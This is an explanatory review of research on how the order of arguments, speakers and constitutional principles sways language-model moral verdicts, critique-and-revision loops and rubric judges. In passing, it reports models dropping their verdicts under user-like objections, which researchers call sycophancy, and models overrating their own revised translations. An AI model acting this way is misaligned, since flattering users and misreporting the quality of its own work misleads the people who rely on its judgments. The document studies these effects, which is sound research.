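The clearest test used verdicts that a model had given in only a minority of its original runs. A model with no memory of such a verdict would usually switch back to its more common one. When the conversation included only the minority verdict, the models switched back 53% as often as expected without memory. When it also included a written rationale, they switched back 37 to 40% as often. An unusual verdict can therefore persist because it is already in the conversation, and a written rationale makes this more likely. If the order of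 the arguments produced that verdict, some of the order effect could carry over into the next answer.

When a message argues against a model's verdict, having that verdict in the conversation can make the model more or less likely to change it. Suttle and Lillis first had models decide a legal case without arguments, then gave them an argument for the other side. The argument came either in a fresh prompt or after the model's own decision in the same conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger thinking budget changed its decision in 11% of the fresh prompts and 55% of the conversations. For Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking, the rate rose from 29% to 88%. For DeepSeek's reasoning model, it fell from 74% to 46%.

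Suttle and Lillis interpret the Claude result as sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. The opposing argument looks like a user's objection when it follows the model's answer in the conversation, but not when it appears in a fresh prompt. A critique and revision loop can likewise present a criticism either as a reply to the model or as material for a new judgment. This choice could matter more than the content of the criticism, and its effect depends on the model.

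### When models read one another's verdicts

Some procedures use several models as critics, which can either judge the draft independently before seeing each other's opinions or take turns. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, compared these arrangements on 1,000 everyday conflicts from an online forum, which they chose because commenters disagreed about them. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose one of five verdicts on who was to blame, including "more information needed".

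In parallel debate, two models first gave their verdicts and reasons independently. If they disagreed, each received the other's response and answered again, for up to four rounds. In sequential debate, the second model received the first model's response before giving its own verdict.

GPT-4.1 rarely revised its verdict in parallel debate. It did so in 3.1% of dilemmas when paired with Claude and 0.6% when paired with Gemini. In the same debates, Claude revised its verdict in 28.2% of dilemmas and Gemini in 41.2%. These percentages include dilemmas on which the models agreed immediately. When the models initially disagreed, GPT-4.1 revised about 9% of its verdicts against Claude and 1% against Gemini, while Claude revised 83% and Gemini 89%.

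In sequential debate, GPT-4.1 was strongly influenced by Claude's verdict. The two models agreed on 66% of dilemmas when they answered independently. When Claude went first, almost 90% of debates ended in agreement in the first round, compared with only 40% when GPT-4.1 went first. Claude thus agreed with GPT-4.1 less often after seeing its verdict than when the two answered separately.

To explain these patterns, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model with two main ingredients. Inertia is a model's tendency to repeat its own previous verdict, and conformity is its tendency to choose verdicts that others have already given. Each possible verdict v receives a score:

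score(v) = θ + φ + α × (1 if v was the model's last verdict, otherwise 0) + γ₁ × (number of times v appeared in earlier rounds) + γ₂ × (number of times v has appeared in the current round)

θ is the model's general tendency to choose the verdict, and φ is how well the verdict suits the dilemma. The coefficient α measures inertia, γ₁ measures conformity to earlier rounds, and γ₂ measures conformity to the current round. The probability of a verdict is proportional to e raised to its score, so e^α, e^γ₁ and e^γ₂ are odds ratios.

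| Model | Inertia | Conformity to earlier rounds | Conformity within the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

Suppose GPT-4.1 is evenly split between two options before its first verdict. If another model has just chosen one of them, the odds that GPT-4.1 chooses it too are 9.2 to 1, or about 90%. For Claude, the probability rises only from 50% to 51%. But if GPT-4.1 has already chosen the other option, its inertia almost cancels the effect of the other model's verdict. Ignoring any conformity to earlier rounds, the probability that it switches is 9.20/(9.20 + 8.31), or 53%.

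In parallel debate, GPT-4.1 always committed to a view before it saw another opinion. By the time it saw one, that opinion came from an earlier round and influenced it much less. This explains how the same model could be the least likely to change its view in one arrangement and the most likely to conform in the other. The effect of order therefore depends on whether a model has formed a view before it sees anyone else's, as well as on who speaks first.

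Speaking order also affected the final verdict in debates among all three models. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude third, more than 70% of dilemmas ended with GPT-4.1's favoured verdict, that the narrator was not at fault. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. Nearly every three-way debate ended in consensus, so agreement among the models did not show that the verdict was independent of speaking order.

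The models' reasons changed along with their verdicts. A separate model labelled the values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy. In parallel debates that went from disagreement to consensus, the overlap between the two models' values rose by 30 to 60%, compared with 6 to 17% in debates that ended without consensus. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's emphasis on personal boundaries and autonomy after changing their verdicts. The labels are rough, since different judges agreed on only about three or four of the five values per response, but the pattern suggests that an earlier opinion can influence which values a model later appeals to, as well as whom it blames.

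Changing the instructions altered how often the models revised their verdicts, but not which models were more flexible. When the prompt gave consensus the same weight as correctness, all three models revised more often, and GPT-4.1's revision rate increased the most. They still did not reach consensus more often, apparently because they sometimes switched to new verdicts instead of moving toward each other's.

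These numbers should not be applied to current systems, because all three models are old and none used the extended reasoning that is common in newer models. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also ran each debate only once, which is adequate for averages over 1,000 dilemmas but not for conclusions about any one of them. The pattern also varied greatly among the models they tested. DeepSeek-V3.2, which they added later, had an inertia odds ratio of about 9.9 but a within-round conformity of 0.5, so another model's verdict made it less likely to choose that verdict. The distinction between inertia and conformity remains useful, because researchers can measure both in any new set of critics.

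### Can a later reason justify a different verdict?

Moral reasoning is defeasible, meaning that a new fact can overturn a reasonable conclusion, as when a child's medical emergency overrides a promise to meet for coffee. One could therefore object that a model that gives weight to later reasons is only doing what good reasoners do.

The objection is sound for interim verdicts, but it does not justify different final verdicts on the same complete set of reasons. Suppose the user adds that the patient with blackouts has sold his car and stopped driving. If the user says this last, a model that had advised reporting the patient should withdraw that advice. If the user says it first, the later argument about danger on the road should have little force. The interim advice may differ, but both conversations should end with advice to keep his blackouts confidential.

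*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) describes a system that handles conflicts between reasons with a formal priority relation, under which a stronger reason overrides a weaker one without deleting it. The ranking depends on what the reasons are, not on when the system receives them. Adding a reason may change the verdict, but the same set of reasons must support the same verdict in any order.

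Bessis and colleagues make the corresponding argument for probabilities. The probability of two pieces of evidence, A and B, is P(A)P(B|A) in one order and P(B)P(A|B) in the other, and the two products are always equal. The conditional terms account for how each piece can change the meaning of the other, so the argument also covers cases such as a witness statement and the later discovery that the witness was drunk.

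When someone estimates a coin's bias from a series of flips, the order of the flips changes the estimates along the way but not the final one. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) starts by assuming that every bias is equally likely. After t flips and h heads, the best estimate of the chance of heads is then (1 + h)/(2 + t). If the flips are heads, heads, heads, tails, the estimates are 0.67, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.67. If the tail comes first, they are 0.33, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.67.

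Language models do not reliably follow this rule. In the same experiment, smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often became too confident. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) compared a language model with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for estimating an unknown function from observations. Given the same observations in different orders, the Gaussian process always reached the same final state, while the language model could reach different ones. Neither experiment involved moral judgments, but both show that it is possible to update on new evidence without being affected by its order.

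The argument depends on the final set of reasons being the same. If a user acts on interim advice, for instance by promising the patient secrecy, that promise is a new reason. A similar problem affects some of Tennant and colleagues' data. When a conversation added a relevant new fact, another model had invented it to oppose whatever the tested model had advised. If swapping the order of the original reasons changed that advice, the two conversations could include different facts, and different final verdicts might then be reasonable. The lean toward later reasons also appeared in conversations without any added fact, so differences in the added facts cannot explain the whole effect. However, the pooled reversal rate may reflect those differences as well as order.

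The argument is harder to apply to a dilemma in which neither reason outranks the other. The priority relation in GRACE is only partial, so it can leave some conflicts unranked. Tennant and colleagues deliberately chose dilemmas about which reasonable people could disagree. If both verdicts are defensible, a model that changes its verdict when the order of the reasons changes has not necessarily made a moral mistake either time.

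But if the model presents each verdict as the result of the reasons, it still misreports what they support. It would do better to say that the reasons are closely balanced, which the study's rating scale allowed for with a score of zero. When someone has to choose, the order of the messages is no better a basis than a coin toss, which is at least openly arbitrary. This is especially important in a revision procedure, where later rounds may treat the verdict as settled and build on it.

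Order effects don't imply that models reason badly about moral questions in general. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) found that models can identify morally relevant facts and weigh considerations as well as human experts or better. A model could give an expert-level answer whichever order the arguments came in, but recommend opposite actions in the two cases. Grading each answer separately would miss this inconsistency.

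## How the order of principles affects critique and revision

In many revision procedures, a model critiques a text against a list of principles, called a constitution, and then revises the text. If the model applies the principles one at a time, a later revision can undo an earlier one. If it reads the whole list and revises once, a principle's position in the list can change how the model applies it.

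### Constitutional AI and its random draws

Many of these procedures build on *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. The only guidance on harm that people provided was a list of about ten principles and a few worked examples. The researchers say they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, for research purposes.

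The procedure starts with a model trained only to be helpful. The model receives a prompt that crowdworkers wrote to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and it recommends an app. A program then draws a principle at random and prompts the model to criticise its answer against that principle. The model writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The program next prompts the model to rewrite the answer based on this criticism, and the model advises against hacking. The new answer has the same format as the old one, so the program can draw another principle and repeat the process. The researchers then pair the original prompt with the last revision and train a model on many such pairs.

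In a second stage, the trained model writes two answers to each prompt, and a model chooses the better one according to a principle. Those choices are used to train a preference model, which then scores answers during further training. The order of the two answers can bias the choices, as in the forced choices described earlier. The sequence of principles in the critique stage is another source of order effects.

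Drawing principles at random prevents any of them from benefiting systematically from its place in that sequence. If a constitution has ten principles and each chain has four revisions, with an independent draw for each, two given principles, such as keeping confidences and preventing serious harm, both appear in only about 10% of chains. When they do, each is equally likely to come later. With a fixed sequence, the same principle would guide the last revision in every chain.

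Even with random drawing, each chain applies the principles in only one order. If chains that end with confidentiality produce advice to stay silent, and chains that end with harm prevention produce advice to report, the training set will contain both kinds of advice for similar dilemmas, and a model trained on it may learn to give either. Random drawing can therefore replace a consistent bias with inconsistent advice, which is fairer on average but of little use to someone who receives only one answer.

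It also makes order effects hard to see. In the same hypothetical set-up, a given principle has a 66% chance of never appearing in a chain, so two chains usually differ in which principles they use as well as in their order.

Order probably matters little for requests like the one about the wifi, because almost any principle about harm leads to a refusal. Bai and colleagues found that repeated revisions made answers progressively less harmful, as one would expect if most revisions push in the same direction. Principles are more likely to conflict when a constitution also covers honesty, kindness, privacy and people's freedom to make their own choices.

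### Revisions that do not commute

Two operations commute if they give the same result in either order. Adding 3 and adding 5 to a number commute, but adding 3 and doubling do not. Revisions might not commute either. The following example is hypothetical.

Suppose a kindness critic and a clarity critic revise the principle "Tell users the truth". The kindness critic adds an exception for unkind truths, and the clarity critic deletes vague exceptions.

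| Step | Kindness critic first | Kindness critic last |
|---|---|---|
| Starting text | Tell users the truth. | Tell users the truth. |
| After the first revision | Tell users the truth, unless it would be unkind. | Tell users the truth. |
| After the second revision | Tell users the truth. | Tell users the truth, unless it would be unkind. |

The clarity critic deletes the exception that the kindness critic adds, but only when the kindness critic goes first. If the clarity critic goes first, it finds nothing to delete, and the exception added afterwards stays. If p is the starting text, K the kindness revision and C the clarity revision, then K(C(p)) has the exception and C(K(p)) does not.

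The two sequences give different results because the second critic acts on what the first has written. Each critic follows the same rule in both sequences, so neither has a position bias. Shuffling the options or arguments inside each critique would therefore not remove the difference.

The kindness critic would also object to the version without an exception, and the clarity critic to the version with one. A text such as "Tell users the truth, unless they have asked not to know" might satisfy both. If the kindness critic had proposed that precise exception, the clarity critic would have left it alone, and both orders would have produced the same text. So when the two orders produce different texts, it can be a sign that the principles conflict as the critics currently read them, and that neither order has resolved the conflict. Further rounds may or may not resolve it.

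### Later designs

One way to avoid a sequence is to use a single principle for each text. Bell, Schertel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Preferences*, where they trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on constitutions of ten principles. For each of 2,000 prompts, a model wrote an answer, criticised it under one randomly selected principle and revised it once. The critique had to list the required changes, and the reviser was told to use only that critique.

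When each text is revised only once, under a single principle, the order of principles cannot affect the text, but no later revision can improve it either. A revision that makes an answer friendlier may also make it less accurate, and the reviser is not given the principle about accuracy. Conflicts between principles then appear as differences between training examples, as they do when principles are drawn at random in longer chains of revisions.

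A survey in the same study suggests another drawback of treating principles separately. Of 51 people who compared two constitutions as wholes, 41 personally preferred the one that Bell and colleagues had built from people's stated reasons and values. Another 50 people rated individual principles from the two constitutions and showed no significant personal preference for either constitution's principles. Choosing between two lists is a different task from rating single sentences, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, people may care about how principles work together, which a critic given only one principle cannot take into account.

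The second stage of the design could still have an order effect. In that stage, GPT-4.1-mini used a random principle to choose between two answers, one sampled at temperature 0.6 and the other at 0.9. The prompt template lists the lower-temperature answer first. If the researchers kept that order throughout, a judge biased toward the first answer would have trained the model toward less varied writing, whatever the principle.

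A different approach is to show the critic all the principles at once. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained five models to draft an answer, compare it with a whole constitution and decide whether to keep or revise it. If a model decides to revise, it writes a critique and a new answer within the same output. Each training prompt came with 8 to 15 principles sampled from a larger pool, so that the models would learn to apply constitutions they had not seen before.

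This design could resolve the conflict between honesty and kindness in one step, because the model can look for wording that satisfies both principles. On new principles, a judge model preferred the trained models' answers in 82.5 to 94.7% of comparisons with the same models given only a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation. Human raters also favoured the trained models overall, but by a smaller margin. These comparisons measure how well answers conform to the constitution, not whether reordering its principles would change them.

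The trained models seldom used the option to keep a draft, which could in principle prevent needless revisions. They revised more than 90% of their drafts on test prompts that the researchers had chosen partly to provoke conflicts with the principles, and one model revised every draft. The training encouraged revision, since two-thirds of the initial examples contained one, and in the later stage a model could earn an extra reward for improving its draft but not for keeping it. If a critic that nearly always revises ran in a repeated loop, the most recent reading of the constitution could change the text many times.

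Models can also revise the principles themselves. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) asked models to propose principles that would explain people's recorded choices between pairs of answers. They then tested each principle on a sample of cases. If a principle predicted people's choices only moderately well, they showed a model some cases the principle had predicted correctly and some it had not, and the model rewrote it.

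The rewritten principles often gained exceptions. One favoured concrete details except when the user had asked for brevity. Another favoured accurate, practical instructions unless correctness was the main concern, in which case it called for accuracy. The first exception resolves a real conflict between detail and brevity. The second adds almost nothing because the principle already called for accuracy, and a critic like the clarity critic above would probably delete it.

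The order of cases could matter here too. Once a principle has applied to more than four cases, the procedure discards it if its accuracy is below a threshold, usually 55%. If the cases are independent, a principle that is right 70% of the time in the long run has a 16% chance of getting at most two of the first five right and being discarded at the first check. With the same cases in another order, the procedure might have kept the principle long enough for it to prove useful. This follows from the published rule, but Clifford and colleagues did not measure it.

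Their main experiments measured how much a list of principles leaves undecided. A language model read the whole list and predicted which answer people preferred. The researchers compared its predictions with a majority vote in which each applicable principle counted once. The two methods agreed on 73% of cases with the original principles and 78% with the refined ones. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since the same model also gave different votes in about a fifth of cases when it applied the same principle twice. But a language model can weigh principles unequally, and the list does not specify how to weigh them.

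If a model judges each principle separately, a majority vote does not depend on the order of the list. In these datasets, voting with the refined principles predicted 64.6% of preferences correctly, nearly as many as the 65.5% predicted by the language model reading the full list. That may not hold for moral principles, where one serious violation can reasonably outweigh several minor advantages.

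### When a critic reads the principles together

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that an item's position in a list affects judgments. The paper tests six models as judges that score texts with a rubric, which is a list of criteria or of descriptions of what each score means. The models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and they come from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families.

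The researchers reordered both the criteria and the score options. For a critic that scores a medical policy from 1 to 5 on confidentiality, harm prevention and fairness, reordering the criteria could mean asking about harm prevention before confidentiality. Reordering the score options could mean describing a 5 before a 1, without changing the criteria. A principle in a constitution is more like a criterion than a score option.

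To test criterion order, Xu and colleagues used 96 short stories with six criteria, such as empathy and coherence, and summaries of 100 news articles with four. They moved each criterion through every position in the list and tested whether its scores changed. They compared scores for the same text, so differences in quality between texts could not produce the effect. Across six judges and ten criteria, 58 of the 60 tests showed a statistically significant effect of position, compared with about three expected by chance.

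The effects were modest on average but sometimes large. Depending on the judge and dataset, the gap between a criterion's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale. The largest gap for any criterion was 0.80 points, from Qwen3.5-9B on the news summaries. On the stories, the same model scored engagement 0.52 points above its usual level when that criterion came first and 0.25 points below when it came fourth.

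These gaps may reflect the influence of earlier scores as well as position. The judges had to write all the scores in the listed order without explaining them, so earlier scores could affect later ones. A low score for empathy might pull down the next score, just as an early guilt rating changed later ratings in the criminal cases. Either mechanism would make a critic's assessment depend on the order of the principles in the constitution.

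In the test of score-option order, the judges assessed one criterion at a time, with the five possible scores listed in different orders. If each score appears equally often in each position, a judge unaffected by order would choose each position 20% of the time. Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 29% of the time on the stories and 31% on the summaries. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first option, choosing it 26% and 28% of the time. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to 20% throughout, so the direction and strength of the bias depended on the model.

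Even modest biases can change which text ranks first. Xu and colleagues ranked sets of four answers to the same prompt by score, once averaging over ten orders of the score options and once using only the usual order from 1 to 5. The top answer differed on 15 to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. For GPT-OSS-120B, which had little overall bias, it still differed on 21 to 38%. A judge can favour the first option for some texts and the last for others, so the biases cancel on average but still affect individual choices.

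Ties may account for part of this result. With only five possible scores, two of four answers can easily share the top score under the usual order, while an average over ten orders would usually separate them. The top answer could then change even if the two methods did not strongly disagree. The figures show that a procedure that keeps only the highest-scoring draft can be sensitive to the order of the options, but they do not measure the share of prompts on which order reversed a clear preference. They also do not directly measure the effect of the order of criteria, because the researchers did not move the criteria in this comparison.

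### Balanced rotations and the value of a few orders

Xu and colleagues used balanced rotations to cancel the effect of position. For scores 1 to 5, they began with the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and repeatedly moved the first option to the end (2, 3, 4, 5, 1, and so on), which gave five orders. Doing the same with the reverse order, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, gave five more. Each score appears exactly twice in each position across the ten orders, so a judge's general preference for a position helps every score equally.

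The reverse rotations also make each option in a pair come first equally often. Option 1 comes before option 2 in four of the five forward rotations and in one of the five reverse rotations, so each comes first in half of the ten orders. The researchers rotated criteria the same way, using 12 orders for six criteria and 8 for four.

Rotations do not balance which items appear next to each other. Among the ten orders of five items, item 2 comes immediately after item 1 four times and after item 3 four times, but never immediately after item 4 or 5. That could matter for principles if reading or scoring one affects how a model applies the next. If a principle about honesty only ever came immediately after one about kindness or one about privacy, the rotations would cancel a preference for early principles but would not show how the model applies the honesty principle immediately after one about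 harm. Random orders allow any principle to come immediately after any other.

Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones in the experiments. In 10 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, there was no detectable difference in how closely the two methods' average scores matched human ratings. Both methods helped most when the judge had a strong bias. Compared with repeating the usual score order ten times, balanced rotations matched human ratings clearly better in 8 of the 12 combinations and clearly worse in none.

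A few orders gave most of this improvement. Averaging over three balanced orders of the score options captured 70% of the gain from averaging over ten, and five orders captured 87%. This is about what we would expect if each order added an independent error with variance v to a text's score. Averaging over n orders would then reduce the variance to v/n, so going from one order to ten would remove 0.9v. Three orders would remove 0.67v, or 74% of that amount, and five would remove 0.8v, or 89%. The comparison is loose, however, because the experiment measured the gain in correlation with human ratings, not the reduction in variance.

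Ten readings in the usual order captured only 8% of this gain, because a judge at temperature zero makes nearly the same error each time.

Three to five orders are a reasonable starting point for average scores, but they may not always be enough. Xu and colleagues measured the 70% and 87% figures for score options and did not report the same breakdown for criteria. A constitution with 20 principles also has far more possible orders than a list of five scores. An average that is accurate across hundreds of texts may still be wrong about the one policy a revision procedure has to decide on.

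Changing the prompt was less effective. An instruction to ignore the order of the score options reduced the measured bias by only 1%, and asking for step-by-step checks reduced it by 8%. Replacing the list with ordinary prose increased it by 21%. Giving examples of a very low and a very high score worked best, reducing the bias by about a third. The training judge in Reflect-Reasoning is instructed to ignore which of two answers comes first. Comparing answers is a different task from choosing a score, but these results give little reason to trust such an instruction without testing it.

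How far the results apply to the strongest current models is uncertain. Xu and colleagues did not test the latest closed models, and they turned off reasoning in the Qwen judges. Increasing reasoning effort in the GPT-OSS judges did not consistently reduce the score-option bias. The judges scored stories, summaries and chatbot answers, so the size of the effect for moral principles is also unknown.

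### Intended rankings and accidental influence

Some principles should have more influence than others. If a constitution ranks preventing serious harm above keeping a confidence, a critic that gives harm prevention more weight is following instructions. But if the critic gives harm prevention more weight only because it is listed first, the extra influence is accidental.

Reflect-Reasoning has no explicit way to set priorities between principles, which the paper lists as a limitation. Its standard prompt tells the model to conform to all the principles. When two of them conflict, the model has to decide which matters more, and it might assume that the one listed first does. That would be a reasonable guess for many human documents, but a mistake if the list is in alphabetical order.

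Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, used a design that helps to separate the rank a constitution gives a value from the position of the clause that states the ranking. They wanted to predict from a model's internal activity how it would resolve a conflict between two values, such as harmlessness and helpfulness. Their longest constitution had 26 clauses, one of which ranked harmlessness above helpfulness in one version and below it in the other. The user's request, the other clauses and the order of the clauses stayed the same, so the clause's position could not explain a difference between the two versions.

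To vary the prompts, the researchers also wrote each clause in three ways and used five fixed orders of the clauses. They did not report a separate effect of clause order, so the study provides no evidence about whether the order matters.

Models may follow a stated ranking better in one direction than in the other. For three pairs of values, Che and Wu tried to predict when three Qwen2.5 models would violate the stated priority. A predictor that used only which value the ranking put first scored between 0.69 and 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score would be about 0.71 if, for example, a model violated the priority in 60% of answers when helpfulness came first and 20% when harmlessness did. So a model's existing preferences can compete with an explicit ranking, wherever the ranking appears.

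A test of whether a principle's position has an unintended effect would need to vary position and stated priority independently. In the hypothetical results below, a critic revises the policy on medical confidentiality many times. The constitution states which principle has priority, and the confidentiality principle appears either first or last. The percentages show how often the revised policy protects the patient's secret.

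| Stated priority | Confidentiality listed first | Confidentiality listed last |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 90% | 80% |
| Preventing harm | 30% | 20% |

Changing the stated priority has the intended effect of moving the result by 60 percentage points in either column, while changing the principle's position has an unintended effect of 10 points in either row. If a constitution ranks its principles by their order on the page, the researcher would have to replace that rule with explicit labels, such as "priority 1" and "priority 2", before shuffling them.

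The distinction also matters when a critic applies principles one at a time. Applying them "in order of priority", starting with the most important, may give the least important principle the most influence over the final text, because the last revision can undo the earlier ones. In the example about honesty, a developer who ranked kindness above clarity and ran the critics in that order would end up with no exception for kindness.

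## When repeated revision enlarges or shrinks an order effect

If the kindness and clarity critics keep taking turns, each kindness revision adds the exception for unkind truths and each clarity revision removes it, however long the loop runs. Other loops settle on a single text, and some reach the same text regardless of the starting order. The size of an order effect in the first draft is therefore a poor guide to its size in the last.

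An order effect from the first round of revision may persist or fade in later rounds. If every round presents the material in the same order, the effects of successive rounds may also add up. The final result can therefore stop depending on the starting point and still have a bias several times larger than any single round would produce.

### A simple model of carry-over

A short equation keeps the two questions apart. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any experiment. Suppose the policy on medical confidentiality has a stance s between −1 (always keep the secret) and 1 (always report the patient). If s(t) is the stance after round t, the next round gives

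s(t+1) = s* + ρ(s(t) − s*) + βo(t)

Here s* is the resting stance, where the loop would settle if order had no effect. ρ is the carry-over, the share of any deviation from s* that remains after a round. β is the one-round order effect, and o(t) is +1 when the order favours reporting and −1 when it favours silence.

Let ρ = 0.8 and β = 0.05. Suppose two runs start 0.4 apart because their first drafts followed different orders, and both runs use the same orders from then on. Each round keeps 80% of the gap, so the initial order effect falls to 0.32 after one round and to about 0.043 after ten.

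Now suppose every round uses the order that favours silence. The first round moves the stance by 0.05. The second keeps 0.04 of that and adds another 0.05, for a total of 0.09, and the total after the third is 0.122. The total approaches β/(1 − ρ) = 0.25, which is five times the one-round effect. If the resting stance is 0.2, a mild preference for reporting, one round cannot reverse it. But by the eighth round the policy favours silence, and the stance eventually settles at −0.05.

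If a coin toss decides the order in each round, the pushes partly cancel. The stance then varies around s* with a standard deviation of β/√(1 − ρ²), or about 0.083. With a resting stance of 0.2, the policy would favour silence in fewer than 1% of rounds.

The table shows how these results depend on carry-over when β stays at 0.05.

| Carry-over | Gap left after ten rounds (from 0.4) | Final bias, fixed order | Standard deviation, random order |
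|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.0004 | 0.10 | 0.058 |
| 0.8 | 0.043 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| 0.95 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.40 | no limit | no limit |

With a carry-over of 1, nothing pulls the stance toward a resting value, so the initial gap never shrinks and a fixed order moves the stance by another 0.05 every round. This drift has no limit in the equation, though a real policy would stop at one end of the scale. Random orders also cause drift, but more slowly, with a standard deviation of 0.16 after ten rounds.

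Carry-over depends partly on the design of the revision loop. It should be low if the model returns to the original dilemma each round and writes a new policy, and high if the model only edits its last draft. Carry-over may come from inertia like that of models in debates, which tended to repeat their own verdicts. It may also come from the influence of one answer on the next. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured this influence in 22 open-weight models. Changing a model's earlier answer from "no" to "yes" shifted its answer to a different question about the same thing, sometimes toward "yes" and sometimes away from it.

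If the model shifted away from its earlier answer, carry-over would be negative, with each round overcorrecting the last. The biases that a fixed order adds in each round would then partly cancel, and with ρ = −0.8 the final bias would be only 0.028. Accumulation is therefore mainly a concern when carry-over is positive.

Researchers have measured something like ρ in models trained on text that earlier models wrote. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) tracked ten generations of this training and found that separate runs became more alike. For LLaMA-2, the change per generation shrank at a fitted rate of about 0.18, which corresponds to a carry-over of e^(−0.18), or 0.84. Filtering the text for quality lowered the rate to 0.09, a carry-over of 0.91. These values are close to the 0.8 in the example, but they describe linguistic features such as word order, and the models were retrained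 rather than asked to revise a text.

A carry-over of 1 is also possible in theory. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) analyses a simple model that learns which symbol tends to follow which, generates new text and learns again from the result. If some of the original texts contain only zeros and the others only ones, then with unlimited samples the model reproduces the starting mixture, whether that is 10% zeros or 90%. An early difference lasts forever because nothing in the process favours one mixture over another.

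### When a small difference decides the outcome

The equation above has only one resting stance, so it cannot describe a loop that reinforces whichever side it already favours. Suppose a critic tends to find new reasons for the position in the current draft, and each round follows the rule

s(t+1) = tanh(2s(t))

where tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between −1 and 1. A policy that starts at 0.05 moves to 0.10, 0.20, 0.37, 0.63 and 0.85, and ends near 0.96. One that starts at −0.05 follows the mirror image of this path and ends near −0.96. Each end point is an attractor, a state toward which repeated revision tends from many starting points. An initial gap of 0.1 has become a gap of 1.9.

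The same rule can also erase a gap of 0.1. Policies that start at 0.30 and 0.40 both end near 0.96. Each round roughly doubles a difference close to zero, but shrinks a difference close to an attractor to about a sixth of its size. Repeated revision therefore enlarges an order effect if it puts two runs on opposite sides of the boundary, and eventually removes it if it leaves them on the same side.

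This is a concern for moral dilemmas because order is most likely to change a verdict near a tie, and in this example the boundary is exactly at the tie. If a policy starts at zero, a push of 0.05 in the first round determines which extreme it reaches, even if order has no effect in later rounds.

Order matters much less once the loop has settled. If every later round adds a push of 0.05 toward silence, a policy that has settled at 0.96 moves only to about 0.90. Dislodging it would take a push of more than 0.27 in every round. A researcher who changed the order only at this stage would see a stable policy and could miss that it resulted from an arbitrary order in earlier rounds.

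### Self-bias in repeated refinement

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) provides early evidence that a bias can grow in a revision loop. It examines self-bias, a model's tendency to overrate its own output. In one task, models translated sentences into English, listed the errors and rewrote the translations. A score of 0 meant a perfect translation and −25 a very poor one. The procedure kept a rewrite only if the model scored it higher than the previous version.

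The models overrated their translations more after ten rounds than at the start. The table compares their scores with those of a graduate student who rated 50 translations from Yoruba at each stage.

| Model | Overrating at the start (points) | Overrating after ten rounds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The human ratings did not measurably improve. In one case, GPT-4 raised its own score from −11 to 0 over two revisions, while the human score was −11 both before and after. The rewrites became more fluent by an automatic measure, so the models may have scored better style as better translation.

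Part of this growth could occur without any favouritism. A rule that keeps a rewrite only when its score rises also keeps scores that are too high by chance. If quality never changed and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of eleven scores would be about 1.6 too high on average. Another experiment by Xu and colleagues fits this explanation. When LLaMA2-7B picked the one it rated highest from several independent translations, its overrating rose from 8.8 points with one candidate to 20.9 with 32.

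The same selection rule could weaken the protection from random ordering. Suppose a critic scores each draft once, after reading the principles in a random order, and some orders happen to produce higher scores. Drafts scored under those orders are more likely to be kept. The order effects would then cancel on average across all drafts, but not across the drafts that the loop keeps. Whether this also moves the policy toward silence or reporting would depend on which drafts benefit from which orders.

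Self-bias levelled off after the fifth round in LLaMA2-70B but kept rising in the 7B and 13B versions. Feedback from a separate program that could consult a human translation reduced the bias and improved the translations. This feedback moved the translations toward a standard that did not depend on the model's earlier opinion.

Later work is more mixed on whether models defend their own writing. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, offered four mid-tier models corrections that a program had confirmed were valid. The models rejected 15.3% of corrections to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4% of corrections to the same drafts. The difference of −5.1 percentage points (95% interval −12.9 to 2.7) showed no detectable preference for their own work. The experiment tested only a single revision step and mechanical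 rules, such as using only capital letters, whereas revising values leaves a model much more room to defend what it wrote.

More rounds of revision do not necessarily correct more mistakes. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) measured how much information models gained toward the right answer over up to five passes. When a model revised its own output, the gains stopped almost immediately after the first pass. If value revision behaves similarly, later rounds may repeat an early mistake without strengthening or correcting it.

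Later rounds can also undo earlier successes. In tests that included GPT-5.2, *Seq@K* (2026) found that a revision could satisfy all the current feedback and still fail because it broke a requirement an earlier draft had met. This resembles the honesty example, in which the last critic reverses the previous one's change. But the experiment did not present the same feedback in different orders, so it cannot show how often order would have changed the result.

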